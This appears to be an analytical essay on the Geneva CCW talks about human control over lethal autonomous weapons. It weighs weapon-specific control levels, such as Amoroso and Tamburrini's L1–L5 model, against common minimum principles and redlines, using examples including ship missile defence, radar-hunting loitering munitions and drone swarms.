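# Whether States Can Avoid Defining Minimum Principles or Redlines for Human Control over Autonomous Weapons

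## Autonomous weapons, human control and the Geneva talks

An autonomous weapon can, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. A person switches it on and sets its operating limits. Its sensors and software then determine what it strikes, and the person who launched it may not know exactly what that will be, or when and where it will happen. States have met in Geneva since 2014 to discuss how much control people must keep over such weapons. They meet under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose documents use the term "lethal autonomous weapons systems" (LAWS). Human control here means the ways people direct and limit a weapon's effects, whether by acting on the weapon itself, such as by switching it off, or by deciding in advance how, where and when to use it.

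### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The definition above is very close to that of the US Department of Defense, which Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, treat as the model of a "standard view". They say the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), Human Rights Watch and many States and scholars share this view, which classifies a weapon by what it does after activation. The US version expressly includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override, as long as the weapon could also continue without the operator. The definition does not require artificial intelligence, and it covers systems that armed forces have owned for decades, such as missiles that home in on enemy radars, systems that intercept incoming missiles, and even landmines.

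A remotely piloted drone is not an autonomous weapon. It has no crew on board, but an explainer from the Turkish outlet A News points out that a human operator may still make every decision about targets and force. The same airframe could become an autonomous weapon with different software, so an observer can learn little from its appearance. Software that only advises on targets, for instance by ranking possible ones from surveillance footage, is not an autonomous weapon either, because a person still has to decide on the attack. These distinctions can be hard for outsiders to make, and A News notes that public information does not always establish how far people took part in a particular strike.

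The CCW's Group of Governmental Experts on LAWS (GGE), where States have done most of the work, has its own characterization. The version in paragraph 25 of its final report of September 2026 covers a system that is capable of identifying, selecting and engaging a target, resulting in loss of life, without intervention by its human operator. Before the group adopted the paragraph, its Chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, put on record how delegations had understood it. According to the UN's machine-made transcript, he said that the words "is capable of" govern everything that follows. A system's intended purpose and primary function do not matter; the group had considered proposals framed in those terms and had not adopted them. An interceptor sold purely as a missile defence would therefore still be covered if it could also find and shoot down a crewed aircraft by itself.

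The Chair also explained the expression "specific group of targets". His remarks imply that the paragraph excludes a weapon that people direct against such a group. He read the expression as a grouping that the people who plan, decide on or carry out the attack have themselves determined, such as a particular formation they have identified. A category or class does not qualify if the system itself works out which objects within it to identify, select and engage. A commander who picks out one armoured column and sends munitions against it has therefore determined a specific group, but one who sends the same munitions to attack any tank in a valley has only named a class, and the weapon stays inside the characterization. Without this reading, a State could have excluded nearly any weapon by calling "all enemy tanks" a group.

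Delegations had disagreed for some time over the word "identify". *Report on the virtual informal consultation of the GGE on LAWS* (Varella, 2025), written for the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, summarises an online consultation in May 2025 at which the United States wanted the word back in the text. The United States argued that a contact mine identifies nothing, since it explodes when something touches it, and that such mines already have their own rules. Austria replied that the word would create a loophole, because by its count only one of the Chair's five examples of loitering munitions (weapons that wait over an area until they find a target) would still be covered. The Chair restored the word. The draft of 18 December 2025, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), characterizes a LAWS as a combination of weapons and technological components that can "identify, select, and engage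 a target". *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) reports that the Chair added a subparagraph to address the concern that the word would narrow the definition, and that some observers found it inadequate.

Lundgren and Wood make the opposite complaint, that the final version is far too broad. A system built only to destroy equipment is still "capable of" causing loss of life, because debris can fall on a town. Their reading of the wording seems right, but how much it matters depends on what the characterization is for. Austria pointed out in 2025 that a broad characterization does not prohibit everything within it. It settles which weapons States are discussing and leaves for later the question of which are unacceptable. The Chair called paragraph 25 a working characterization.

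### Three rules for every attack

International humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict, applies to autonomous weapons, and three of its rules come up constantly in the Geneva talks. Distinction requires parties to a conflict to attack only combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The rule on precautions requires attackers to take all feasible steps to spare civilians.

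Suppose a commander wants to destroy an artillery battery at the edge of a village. Distinction allows her to aim at the guns but not the houses. Proportionality requires her to hold off if the blast would probably kill many villagers to damage one gun. The rule on precautions may require her to choose a smaller warhead or wait until the road beside the guns is empty.

If she uses an autonomous weapon that searches the area for two hours, the same rules apply, but she has to make these judgements before she knows which object the weapon will strike or when. She has to anticipate, for example, that a bus might drive past the guns in the second hour. The United Kingdom stressed this forward-looking side of the law at the GGE's last session, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). It cited Article 57 of Additional Protocol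 I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, which calls for judgements about expected effects and anticipated military advantage.

### How the Convention works

The CCW is a framework treaty. The convention contains general provisions, and the limits on weapons are in separate protocols, including those on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. A State that joins must accept at least two protocols but may choose which, so a new protocol on autonomous weapons would bind only the States that consented to it. The treaty's 128 parties meet every year, and about every five years they hold a Review Conference, which can consider proposals for new protocols.

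The parties decide by consensus, so one State can block what all the others want. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) blames years of stalemate on States that used this rule to prevent progress. Under the same rule, States can also agree on a text while disagreeing about its effect. Hours before the GGE adopted its 2026 report, Türkiye said it was ready to join the consensus, but in the same statement it stated that the text creates no new legal obligations and that the group's work should not serve as a step towards a binding instrument.

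In 2013, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the parties agreed to hold an informal meeting of experts. Such meetings took place each year from 2014 to 2016, when the parties set up the GGE. In 2019 they endorsed a set of guiding principles. The GGE's report of May 2023 concluded, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report* (2023), that States must ensure compliance with international law throughout the life cycle of these weapons. Later that year the parties instructed the group to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The Chair tabled a draft, the "rolling text", in 2024 and revised it repeatedly over 30 days of formal meetings in three years. The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, according to the Chair's presentation at a preparatory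 meeting in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He had stopped the clock that afternoon, and Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) puts the end of the talks in the early hours of 5 September. The Seventh Review Conference met in November and closed on the 21st with a two-year mandate to develop an instrument whose legal nature remains open, as News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reported.

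Most States that want new rules favour a two-tier approach, which would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. In the United Nations transcript for 3 September 2026, Switzerland said one of its tests for that day's draft was whether it contained "clear prohibitions of certain systems and effective regulations of others". A year earlier, in ICT4Peace's *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025), 42 States said the rolling text had this structure and was a sufficient basis for negotiations. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that Julien Thoni, President of the Review Conference, said work over the next two years would clarify which weapons States can prohibit under IHL and which they can only regulate.

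Russia told the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing arguments for additional restrictions or prohibitions. Of the States that accept the two tiers, Ireland has tied them most directly to human control. At the May 2025 consultation, it proposed that States prohibit systems over which people cannot exercise appropriate control and judgement, and adopt measures that make such control possible for all other systems.

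### From "meaningful human control" to "control and human judgement"

"Meaningful human control" is the oldest of the phrases, and civil society groups introduced it early in the debate. In 2025, Article 36, a British organisation that works on weapons law, described such terms as an "overarching shorthand" for the human element and said that more specific obligations would have to give them substance.

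By then the Chair had put a different phrase into the rolling text, "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Varella lists Australia, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Germany, Ireland, the United Kingdom and the ICRC among its supporters, although Austria and Belgium would also have liked the word "meaningful". Brazil thought the phrase elegantly expressed that the control a weapon requires varies with the system, the environment and the mission. Israel, Russia and the United States opposed it. The United States objected that the phrase was new, that it had no basis in treaty or customary law, and that States would interpret it differently. It thought the group should instead spell out the existing rules and the measures that put them into practice. Australia supported the phrase but conceded part of this objection, since it regarded control as a means of complying with IHL and not as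 a separate legal requirement.

The worry about different readings had some basis, since delegations that liked the phrase disagreed about what "judgement" and "control" meant. The United Kingdom used "judgement" to mean the ability to decide where, when and how to use a weapon, and "control" to mean the means of intervening across the weapon's life cycle and limiting its effects in use. South Africa used "judgement" in much the same way but tied control to direct engagement with the weapon, with human oversight throughout the targeting process. A limit that someone set the day before can therefore count as control on the British reading, but probably not on the South African one.

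The draft report of July 2026 still contained "human judgement and control", as the ICRC's working paper (2026) shows. At the last session, the Chair proposed changing this to "control and human judgement". Israel and others thought that the old wording, read as one concept, suggested that a person must control the weapon throughout its operation, while Portugal was concerned that control should remain inherently human. The United Kingdom backed the new order. Greece and Canada preferred the old one but said they could accept the change, Greece because the rest of the paragraph made clear that humans exercise the control. The ICRC, which has pressed for binding rules for years, agreed at the same meeting that IHL does not necessarily require direct human control over the weapon itself. In its view, the law requires people to control the weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific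 attack. The report that the group adopted contains a requirement of "control and human judgement".

So the delegations that argued over the phrase were closer on the substance than they might seem. Few of them want one fixed form of control for every autonomous weapon, but they disagree about what follows from that. Russia told the preparatory meeting in September 2026 that States should each decide on the specific forms and methods of control. Austria warned at the same meeting against "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations". They differ over whether States can simply say that control depends on the weapon, or must also agree on minimum principles, redlines or both that hold for every autonomous weapon. Minimum principles are requirements that every permitted use must meet, by whatever means suit it. Redlines prohibit a kind of weapon or use, however carefully people control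 it.

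## Why the control a weapon needs depends on the weapon and its use

An autonomous weapon strikes when its sensors detect something that matches its target profile, the sensor pattern it treats as a target. The outcome therefore depends partly on the surroundings, so users cannot fully determine it in advance (ICRC, 2026). A profile that causes few problems in one place can be dangerous in another. A weapon set to attack anything that flies very fast towards a ship will detect little except missiles on the open sea, but one set to attack anything shaped like a military lorry will detect many lorries in a town, most of them civilian.

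A uniform control model requires the same form of control for every autonomous weapon, whatever the weapon's use. In its simplest version, a person must approve each target before the weapon attacks it. The benefits and drawbacks of this requirement differ greatly between weapons.

### One rule applied to three weapons

*Stepping back from the brink* (Sauer, 2021) describes a frigate whose combat system fires only at anti-ship missiles, and whose crew uses the autonomous mode only for brief periods in the uncluttered environment of the sea. The crew may have seconds between detecting a missile and being hit. The missiles carry no people, and there are probably few civilians nearby. If an operator had to approve each interception, he would need to notice the alarm, judge it and confirm it within those seconds, possibly for several missiles at once, and approving too late would have the same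 effect as refusing. Requiring approval would also gain the ship little, since there is hardly ever a reason to let an incoming missile through. The serious risk is that the system fires at something other than a missile, and the crew can reduce that risk mainly by choosing when and where to switch the system on.

A loitering munition that hunts radars is a harder case. The Israeli Harpy NG can fly over an assigned area for up to nine hours, searching for enemy radar signals and attacking their source without further human involvement. An operator might have hours to follow its flight but little time to decide once a radar starts transmitting, because the radar's crew can switch it off again. The target is equipment, but people may be working beside it. Whether civilians are present depends on the radar's location, which can change during the flight if the enemy drives a mobile radar from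 an empty hillside to a spot beside a hospital. A person with a camera image could notice the hospital, but a sensor that registers only radar signals could not. But the attacker needs a communications link over enemy territory to get that image and send back an approval. Sauer lists operating without such links among the main military attractions of autonomy, because an enemy can jam or hijack them and they make the weapon easier to detect.

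Suppose twenty drones search a town for military vehicles. Unlike an interceptor, a drone that can circle usually does not have to strike at once, so a person has time to look at any one vehicle. The military vehicles have people in them, and civilians drive similar vehicles on the same streets. Human approval is most useful here, since a person may recognise an ambulance, a family in an old army lorry or soldiers who are trying to surrender. Sauer reaches the same conclusion about an AI-enabled tank gun in a town. He thinks a person with enough awareness of the situation must trigger every shell. But approval takes attention. If each of the twenty drones finds one candidate within ten minutes, a single operator has thirty seconds for each and will be tempted to keep approving strikes. The attacker can add operators or send fewer drones, but then loses some of the advantage of having one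 person run a large group.

So the same rule could get the frigate sunk, would be more helpful in some places than others for the radar hunter, and is probably right for the town. The opposite uniform rule, that a person need only approve the launch, might be acceptable for the frigate but would be reckless in the town. ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* states that the more complex the environment and the task, the greater the need for direct human control.

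Sauer concludes that there is no "one-size-fits-all standard" of meaningful human control. He distinguishes control by design, which requires a minimum standard of interaction between person and machine, from control in use, which people exercise case by case. He thinks defence against incoming munitions is a worthwhile use of autonomy and raises no humanitarian concern by itself, while arguably all other targets need more human involvement. But even the frigate's automatic defensive fire may kill people if crewed aircraft join a mass missile attack. Sauer generally thinks that letting an algorithm decide to kill violates human dignity, but he says this desperate self-defence could be acceptable after the fact.

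Sauer wants a binding legal obligation to keep meaningful human control, and he belongs to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), which helped to found the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Weapon-specific control therefore has support from some advocates of new rules, as well as being an argument for States that would like to avoid them.

### The air-defence objection

Singapore raised a problem like the frigate's at the GGE's last session when it objected to wording proposed by Ireland. The wording would have required people to retain the capacity to give effect to their judgement "throughout the operation of the system". According to the United Nations transcript, Singapore replied that this seemed to impose constant human control, which contradicted the notion of autonomy and was impossible in practice. It gave the example of a hypothetical air-defence system. When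 threats arrive within seconds, it said, a person is unlikely to have the cognitive ability or the capacity to intervene meaningfully while the system operates.

Finland shared the concern and wanted to delete the phrase. It argued that all weapons have a point of no return, after which nobody can abort the attack. Norway read the Irish wording differently, as meaning that if the law requires someone to make a judgement at a certain time, that person must be able to apply the result to the weapon at that time, but need not steer it constantly. Norway said that a determination before activation may be enough in some cases, but that the duty of constant care in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires reassessment when circumstances change.

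Singapore's objection seems decisive against requiring human approval of each interception, but it shows much less about control in general. The frigate's crew can still decide where the system may fire, switch it on when a threat is likely and switch it off afterwards, all of which Norway's reading allows. The objection also does not apply to slower weapons, because it depends on an interceptor having only seconds to act. The operator of a radar-hunting munition may have hours in which a further human check could be useful.

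Ireland did not ask for a uniform model of control. As Pakistan pointed out, the Irish text stated that it did not imply constant direct human control, and the United Arab Emirates asked that the text avoid any single model. Sri Lanka came closest to demanding one. It opposed the idea that people could exercise control "indirectly" and said that a responsible chain of command required real-time control, although it also acknowledged the practicalities of real operations.

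*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) takes the objection further and proposes replacing meaningful human control altogether. It argues that direct human control cancels the speed that makes autonomy useful, and that it fails when an enemy cuts the communications link. The paper would model the relation between person and machine on "mission command", in which a commander sets the purpose and limits of an operation and lets subordinates decide how to carry it out. But it defines meaningful human control as a supervisory relationship with direct oversight and intervention, so its criticism applies only to that form. A commander who sets an area and a target profile in advance already exercises control in the wider sense used in Geneva. The proposed replacement is also difficult to apply to machines, because mission command depends on mutual trust, a principle the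 paper itself lists as inapplicable to them.

### Amoroso and Tamburrini's model

If no single form of control fits every weapon, someone has to work out which form fits which. Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini, of the universities of Cagliari and Naples, have offered one of the most detailed answers. In 2019 Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, set out five levels of interaction between person and machine, which they adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

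- **L1:** A person selects the targets and starts any attack.
- **L2:** Software suggests possible targets and a person chooses which to attack.
- **L3:** Software selects the targets and a person must approve them before the attack.
- **L4:** Software selects and attacks targets while a person supervises, with the power to override its choices and abort the attack.
- **L5:** Software selects and attacks targets on the basis of the mission set at the planning or activation stage, with no further human involvement.

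Every uniform model applies a single point on this scale to all weapons and uses. Amoroso and Tamburrini criticise the Dutch government's "wider loop" approach as too permissive. It treats control by commanders at the planning stage as sufficient. That may work for deliberate targeting, where planners know that a military objective exists and can map it with reasonable certainty. It does not work well for dynamic targeting, where the weapon attacks targets that emerge during the operation, because the conditions that justified the launch may have changed by the time of the strike. Amoroso and Tamburrini also reject models that allow no autonomy. These would rule out defences such as the US Phalanx, the Israeli Iron Dome and the German MANTIS, whose use against incoming shells and missiles has caused little legal or ethical dispute.

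They also reject requiring supervision with a veto for every weapon (L4), though it looks like a sensible compromise. As attacks speed up, the machine's decisions may happen too fast for the supervisor to correct. People also tend to trust a machine's decisions too much, and this "automation bias" gets worse when their only job is to override decisions the machine has already made.

#### What the human is there to do

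Amoroso and Tamburrini ask what control is for, rather than how much is enough. They assign people three roles and require them to fill all three whenever they use a weapon.

A person must be a *fail-safe actor*, who keeps a malfunction from causing an attack on civilians or excessive harm. Machines make different mistakes from people. In tests, researchers have fooled image-recognition systems into mistaking school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles, errors a human operator would easily notice. Even a machine with a better average record than soldiers could therefore make a disastrous error that a soldier would have avoided.

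A person must also be an *accountability attractor*, meaning someone who can bear criminal responsibility if the attack is unlawful. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge. If a weapon does something its commander could not have foreseen, a court might find neither, and the programmers and manufacturers can point to their own limited roles. Hepworth and colleagues deny that this gap exists, because a chain of human decisions always leads to a weapon's deployment. They are right that somebody always orders the launch, but that person's place in the chain of command does not prove what they knew or intended. This is the gap that worries Amoroso and Tamburrini.

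The remaining role is *moral agency enactor*. A moral agent, not a machine, must make the decisions that affect people's lives, physical integrity and property, including those of combatants. The philosopher Susanne Burri disputes the idea behind this role. She argues that a machine that attacks as programmed is no more disrespectful than a lion that hunts its prey. Readers who agree with her can reject this role and still accept much of the model, because the other two roles do not depend on it.

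These roles also explain why the setting matters so much. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich has proposed that a commander controls an outcome if some order would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations, and if it would not occur in any of them without the order. Conditions on the open sea change little from hour to hour, so a commander can be fairly confident that the real situation will resemble the one she planned for. She cannot have that confidence in a town full of traffic, where the same order gives her much less control.

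#### The if-then rules and the default

The model gets from roles to levels through rules of the form "if the weapon and its use have these features, then this level of control is required". Amoroso and Tamburrini's *Filling the Empty Box* sorts the features into three groups. The "what" features include whether the mission is defensive or offensive, whether the targeting is deliberate or dynamic, and whether there are people in or at the target. The "where" features cover the surroundings, especially any civilians, friendly forces and enemy autonomous systems. The "how" features cover the weapon's abilities. Loitering, learned decision-making and swarming make its behaviour harder to predict and raise the required level of control.

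One of their sample rules requires people to supervise a weapon and be able to override it (L4) if it only defends against objects and operates in a sufficiently structured setting. Other rules would allow L3 for deliberate targeting, because planners have already chosen the target and an operator only needs to confirm that nothing relevant has changed. L3 could also be enough for attacks on people in places without civilians, such as a desert or the high seas, because someone would still check for wounded or surrendering soldiers before approving the attack.

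They consider L5 incompatible with meaningful human control, except where limits on time and space are so tight that each targeting decision can reliably be traced to a person. They do not count a salvo of missiles fired at a specific line of tanks as L5, even if the missiles divide the tanks among themselves, because a person chose those tanks. The Chair of the GGE made a similar distinction in 2026 when he explained what "specific group of targets" meant.

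When no agreed rule covers a use, the highest levels of control, L1 or L2, apply by default, and only States acting together can create exceptions. This makes the model stricter than the emphasis on flexibility suggests, because even human approval of each target, the uniform rule that failed badly on the frigate, is L3, which is weaker than the default. A new kind of weapon would be restricted until States agreed to relax the rules, rather than permitted until they agreed to ban it, as it would be under a list of prohibitions.

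Of the three example weapons, only the frigate's missile defence qualifies for L4. The radar-hunting munition falls under the default because it is offensive and loiters, so armed forces could not use a Harpy as it now works. The drones in the town also fall under the default because they swarm, pursue targets that appear during the mission and attack occupied vehicles among civilians.

According to the ICRC, a supervisor needs awareness of the situation, enough time to intervene, and a means of doing so. Singapore's point was that there isn't enough time. The frigate's operator can shut the whole system down, but may never manage to veto an individual interception. Amoroso and Tamburrini themselves warn that supervision of very fast weapons can give only an illusion of control. Their exception for missile defence is still reasonable, but mostly because shooting at missiles is harmless, and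 the veto adds little to that justification.

#### What stays the same

Much of this theory of differentiated control stays the same across weapons and uses. The three roles apply to every weapon, the default applies everywhere, and L5 is ruled out except under very tight limits. States would agree on the exceptions together. Amoroso and Tamburrini describe the approach as differentiated but based on "unifying grounds", and propose a treaty with a general provision requiring meaningful human control over all weapons, followed by parts on training, design and use.

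A rule that assigns L4 to one use and L2 to another needs a reason for treating them differently, and the three roles provide it. Without them, a State could say that two weapons need different levels of control, but could not explain why or show that another State had chosen the wrong level. Sauer's argument also has a fixed part, though a smaller one, since he lets control in use vary but expects a minimum standard in design. Neither theory supports the conclusion that States need not agree on anything because control depends on the weapon.

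### Who writes the rules, and what happens when a weapon moves

The model's weakest part is the wording of its rules. Amoroso and Tamburrini have worded the exception for defensive systems in at least three ways. In their report for ICRAC, they applied L4 to systems that defend sites or vehicles with people in them, and in *Filling the Empty Box*, to systems with exclusively defensive functions. By 2021 they were suggesting it might be acceptable only for systems with exclusively defensive functions against objects.

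These differences in wording affect what Sauer's frigate could do when attacked by missiles and crewed aircraft. Under either of the earlier wordings, the ship's automatic system could fire at the aircraft with a person supervising. Under the latest one, the exception covers only systems whose function is directed solely at objects, so it would not cover a system that fires at crewed aircraft, and a person would have to choose the targets. If two authors who share the same principles can arrive at rules with such different results, the 128 parties to the CCW would find it much harder to agree on one.

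Reducing just eight of the features to a yes or no (offensive or defensive, deliberate or dynamic, people at the target, civilians nearby, enemy autonomous systems nearby, loitering, learning and swarming) gives 256 combinations. The default is a sensible way to handle this, because States need to negotiate only the few combinations for which they want less control. If they decided by consensus, a single State could block a bad exception, but it could also block the default itself, and a government that owns Harpy-like munitions has an obvious reason to do so. Amoroso and Tamburrini hope that negotiable exceptions would reduce resistance from States that worry about systems like Iron Dome. That seems plausible for missile defence but not for weapons that the default would take out of use.

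Someone also has to apply the rules. Amoroso and Tamburrini suggest that States might have to tell the other parties which weapons they want to handle outside the default and which exception they rely on. This would expose doubtful claims to criticism, but it would leave open who decides whether a particular stretch of coast is a "sufficiently structured" setting. In practice, the State using the weapon would make that judgement first.

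Moving a weapon to a new setting can change how much human control it needs, because the rules apply to how a weapon is used, not to the model. Britain's Brimstone missile has a mode in which it searches for targets within a box that an operator has marked out, and an earlier version had only this mode. That version allowed too little human control for the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, and in 2007 the Royal Air Force issued an urgent requirement to modify the missile so that a person could select the target with a laser. This is a good reason for Sauer's minimum standard in design, because a commander cannot move up to L1 or L2 in the field if the weapon has no way to receive her choice of target.

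The frigate would face a problem that better hardware could not solve if it sailed into a busy harbour with its missile defence switched on. Missiles would still arrive within seconds, but ferries, airliners and houses would now be nearby. If the harbour is not a sufficiently structured setting, the sample rule does not apply and a person must choose each target, which Singapore's objection shows to be unworkable. The captain would have to switch the system off, or States would need another rule for harbours. Amoroso and Tamburrini accept Iron Dome, which protects populated areas, so they presumably do not think that the presence of civilians always rules out L4, but their rules do not specify when it does.

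A setting can also change while the weapon stays where it is. Over nine hours, a market could open under a loitering munition or a column of refugees could arrive. A classification made at launch may be wrong by the time of the strike, so someone has to be responsible for noticing the change.

According to the United Nations transcript, Sri Lanka warned that militaries could easily invoke the operational context to lower the threshold of control. Under Amoroso and Tamburrini's model, a commander who did this without an agreed exception would still be bound by the strict default. If a text says only that control depends on the context, it sets no default, and she could invoke the context to justify less control over every attack.

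## Minimum principles, redlines and the argument for a common baseline

On 1 September 2026 the GGE discussed a list of four measures: a responsible chain of command in which a person assesses the legal obligations; limits on an operation's scale, duration, area and types of target; a bar on substantial changes to the mission unless a person makes or authorises them; and the ability to deactivate or neutralise the weapon in time. According to the United Nations transcript, the ICRC said that every autonomous weapon requires all four, although the details will vary. Canada did not regard them as existing or cumulative obligations. Israel called them practical tools that may help in specific circumstances, and Australia could not support wording that required them in every case. Norway thought the Chair's phrase introducing the list was clever because it made the measures neither mandatory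 nor optional.

A phrase like that can keep all States in the negotiations, but it doesn't specify what a State would be doing wrong if it ignored the list. That depends on the kind of commitment the list contains.

### Four kinds of commitment

The strictest kind of commitment is a redline. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes one for autonomous weapons that are triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of a person, or whose target profile represents a person. If States adopted it, an autonomous munition that targets soldiers would remain unacceptable even if a commander shortened its flight or monitored it through a camera.

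A minimum principle sets a required result without prescribing how to achieve it. Suppose it requires users to be able to anticipate and limit the effects of an attack. A commander with a radar-hunting munition might meet this requirement by restricting the munition to a short search in an area without civilians, or by watching the area and keeping a communications link. If she can't meet it by any means, she must not launch.

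The short search and the link are control measures. Omitting one is not necessarily wrong, because another may serve the same purpose. Voluntary good practice is weaker still, since a commander can omit it without having to replace it. Varella reports that in May 2025 Austria suggested an annex with examples of best practices, which would be a natural place for voluntary good practice.

Drafters can move a requirement from one of these categories to another by changing a verb. Israel wanted to introduce the list of measures with the words "can include, where appropriate, the following". Bangladesh complained that expressions such as "can limit" already risked making essential safeguards optional.

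Armed forces are currently more careful with autonomous weapons than this bargaining might suggest. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* reports that they typically use these weapons only against targets such as missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians, and that an operator supervises almost all of the weapons in real time and can intervene. But this practice does not commit armed forces to keeping these limits, and the ICRC also sees a recent trend towards loosening the constraints on where they use the weapons and against what.

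The United States, which had opposed any umbrella phrase about human control, told the GGE that IHL's rules on attacks always require three things: a responsible chain of command through which people apply the rules, an assessment of the weapon's anticipated effects, and measures that limit civilian harm. Feasibility affects how thorough these must be but not whether they are needed. By contrast, deactivating the weapon or intervening in its operation is sometimes not feasible. The United States called all of these "measures", but the three it considers always necessary are minimum principles in the sense used here. So even a government wary of new standards accepts that some requirements hold for every autonomous weapon, though it thinks existing law already contains them.

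### Common without being uniform

Legal theory's distinction between rules and standards helps here. Louis Kaplow, in *Rules versus Standards* (1992), separates them by when the law gets its content. Lawmakers settle the content of a rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, before people act. Much of the content of a standard, such as a ban on driving at an excessive speed, is settled only when someone applies it to what a driver did. Duncan Kennedy had stressed in *Form and Substance in Private Law Adjudication* (1976) that a standard refers directly to one of the law's objectives, whereas a rule relies on easily recognised facts. A rule that people may make contracts from the age of 21 therefore admits some who lack judgement and excludes some who have it.

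Two American cases about railway crossings show what can go wrong with a rule. In 1927 the Supreme Court held, in an opinion by Justice Holmes, that a driver who could not otherwise be sure whether a train was dangerously near had to stop and get out to look. The Court limited that ruling in 1934. Justice Cardozo pointed out that getting out was futile or even dangerous at some crossings, since a hidden train could arrive while the driver got back into his seat. Drivers still had to take reasonable care, but what that involved depended on the crossing.

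Requiring human approval of every target, like Holmes's rule, is sensible in many situations, but it could result in Sauer's frigate being sunk. Without that requirement, the frigate's captain would still have obligations, just as drivers still owed a duty of care after Cardozo's opinion. A requirement is common if it applies to everyone, and uniform if it also prescribes the same conduct for everyone. Most minimum principles would be standards, which are usually common but not uniform.

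A redline can be a rule or a standard. A ban on target profiles that represent people is close to a rule, because an inspector with access to the software could check compliance without knowing how a commander planned to use the weapon. The July 2026 draft also prohibited using autonomous weapons if nobody can anticipate and limit their effects in an attack as IHL requires. That is a standard, because someone has to judge whether the users understood those effects well enough.

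A useful intermediate form is a duty to set a limit, with the figure left to the user. The ICRC pointed out to the GGE that the listed measures contain no figure for the size of the area or the maximum time. Under a duty to set a time limit, one commander might allow ten minutes over a valley and another several hours over empty sea, and both could comply. A commander who set no limit would be in breach, and showing this would not require working out the right figure.

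### Control over the weapon and control over its effects

The ICRC holds that IHL requires control over a weapon's effects, and not necessarily direct control over the weapon. Its March 2024 *Submission on Autonomous Weapon Systems to the United Nations Secretary-General* derives this requirement from the ban on indiscriminate attacks, under which users must be able to direct a weapon at a specific military objective and limit its effects, and from proportionality, which requires them to form reasonable expectations about civilian harm. In September 2026 the ICRC told the GGE that this requirement was not new. It described a layered response that would first prohibit the weapons that are hardest to control and then restrict the others.

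Delegations also distinguish direct from indirect control, and the two distinctions are easy to confuse. Direct control roughly means acting on the weapon while it operates. Indirect control works through conditions people set by other means, such as the weapon's target profile or the area where it may search. Human Rights Watch complained in May 2025 that nobody had clarified the terms, and Austria added that indirect control is not simply earlier control.

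If States want control in order to protect people, they should require control over a weapon's effects in every case, and direct control over the weapon is one way to get it. A fence that keeps civilians out of a defended area also controls the weapon's effects, though it does nothing to the weapon itself. An off switch that the operator has no time to press formally gives her direct control over the weapon, but almost no control over what it does. Human Rights Watch made much the same point when it said that the value of a "kill switch" depends on how long the operator has to intervene.

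This still leaves open what human control requires of the person using the weapon. The Chair's draft allowed indirect control provided that people determined, on the basis of the anticipated effects, that the use would comply with IHL. Pakistan objected that such a determination could become a substitute for control. A commander might make it carefully and in good faith but have no means of constraining what the weapon then did. Pakistan therefore distinguished care, a standard of conduct, from capacity, an ability to act. Israel wanted to delete the requirement for a determination and require only that the use comply with IHL, because in its view the law requires an outcome and not a particular way of deciding.

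Israel's version seems too weak to describe control. A weapon that nobody understood could, by luck, strike only lawful targets, and its use would still meet Israel's standard. Pakistan's demand for capacity is better and need not be as burdensome as it may sound, because a commander can exercise capacity before launch. If she can confine the weapon to an empty stretch of sea for ten minutes, she has constrained its effects even if she cannot intervene after launch. The demand is burdensome only if "capacity" means the ability to intervene at any moment, which Pakistan did not ask for.

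### Must a person be able to switch the weapon off?

Human Rights Watch (2026) urged the GGE to keep in its text the ability to deactivate or neutralise the weapon. Requiring that a human be able to deactivate it looks like a minimum principle, but some munitions have no link through which anyone could recall them.

An ordinary artillery shell is not generally considered unacceptable just because it cannot be recalled. The gunner has already chosen where it will land, and it lands within a minute or so. An autonomous munition can keep selecting targets after the last human judgement, so that judgement may no longer be sound when the munition strikes. The ability to switch it off is valuable because it lets someone stop an attack if circumstances have changed.

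A munition that searches one square kilometre of empty desert for sixty seconds and then destroys itself would fail the requirement as worded, because no person can deactivate it. But very little can change in sixty seconds, and the commander could realistically assess everything it might hit before launching it. If a weapon can fail a requirement and still achieve the requirement's purpose, the requirement is a control measure written as a principle. Read literally, the demand for an off switch is a uniform model on a small scale, because it applies the same control measure to every weapon.

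Several delegations have tried to loosen the deactivation requirement. China wanted designers to build in deactivation and self-destruction "as needed", and noted that some small systems shut down automatically when they lose their connection. The United States borrowed from the CCW's protocol on mines and proposed measures, to the extent feasible, to neutralise or deactivate a weapon once it no longer serves the military purpose for which it was activated. The ICRC's stricter 2024 submission would require human supervision and timely deactivation to the maximum extent feasible. A weapon that does not allow timely intervention would need an effective self-destruction or self-neutralisation mechanism, plus a back-up such as a battery that runs out.

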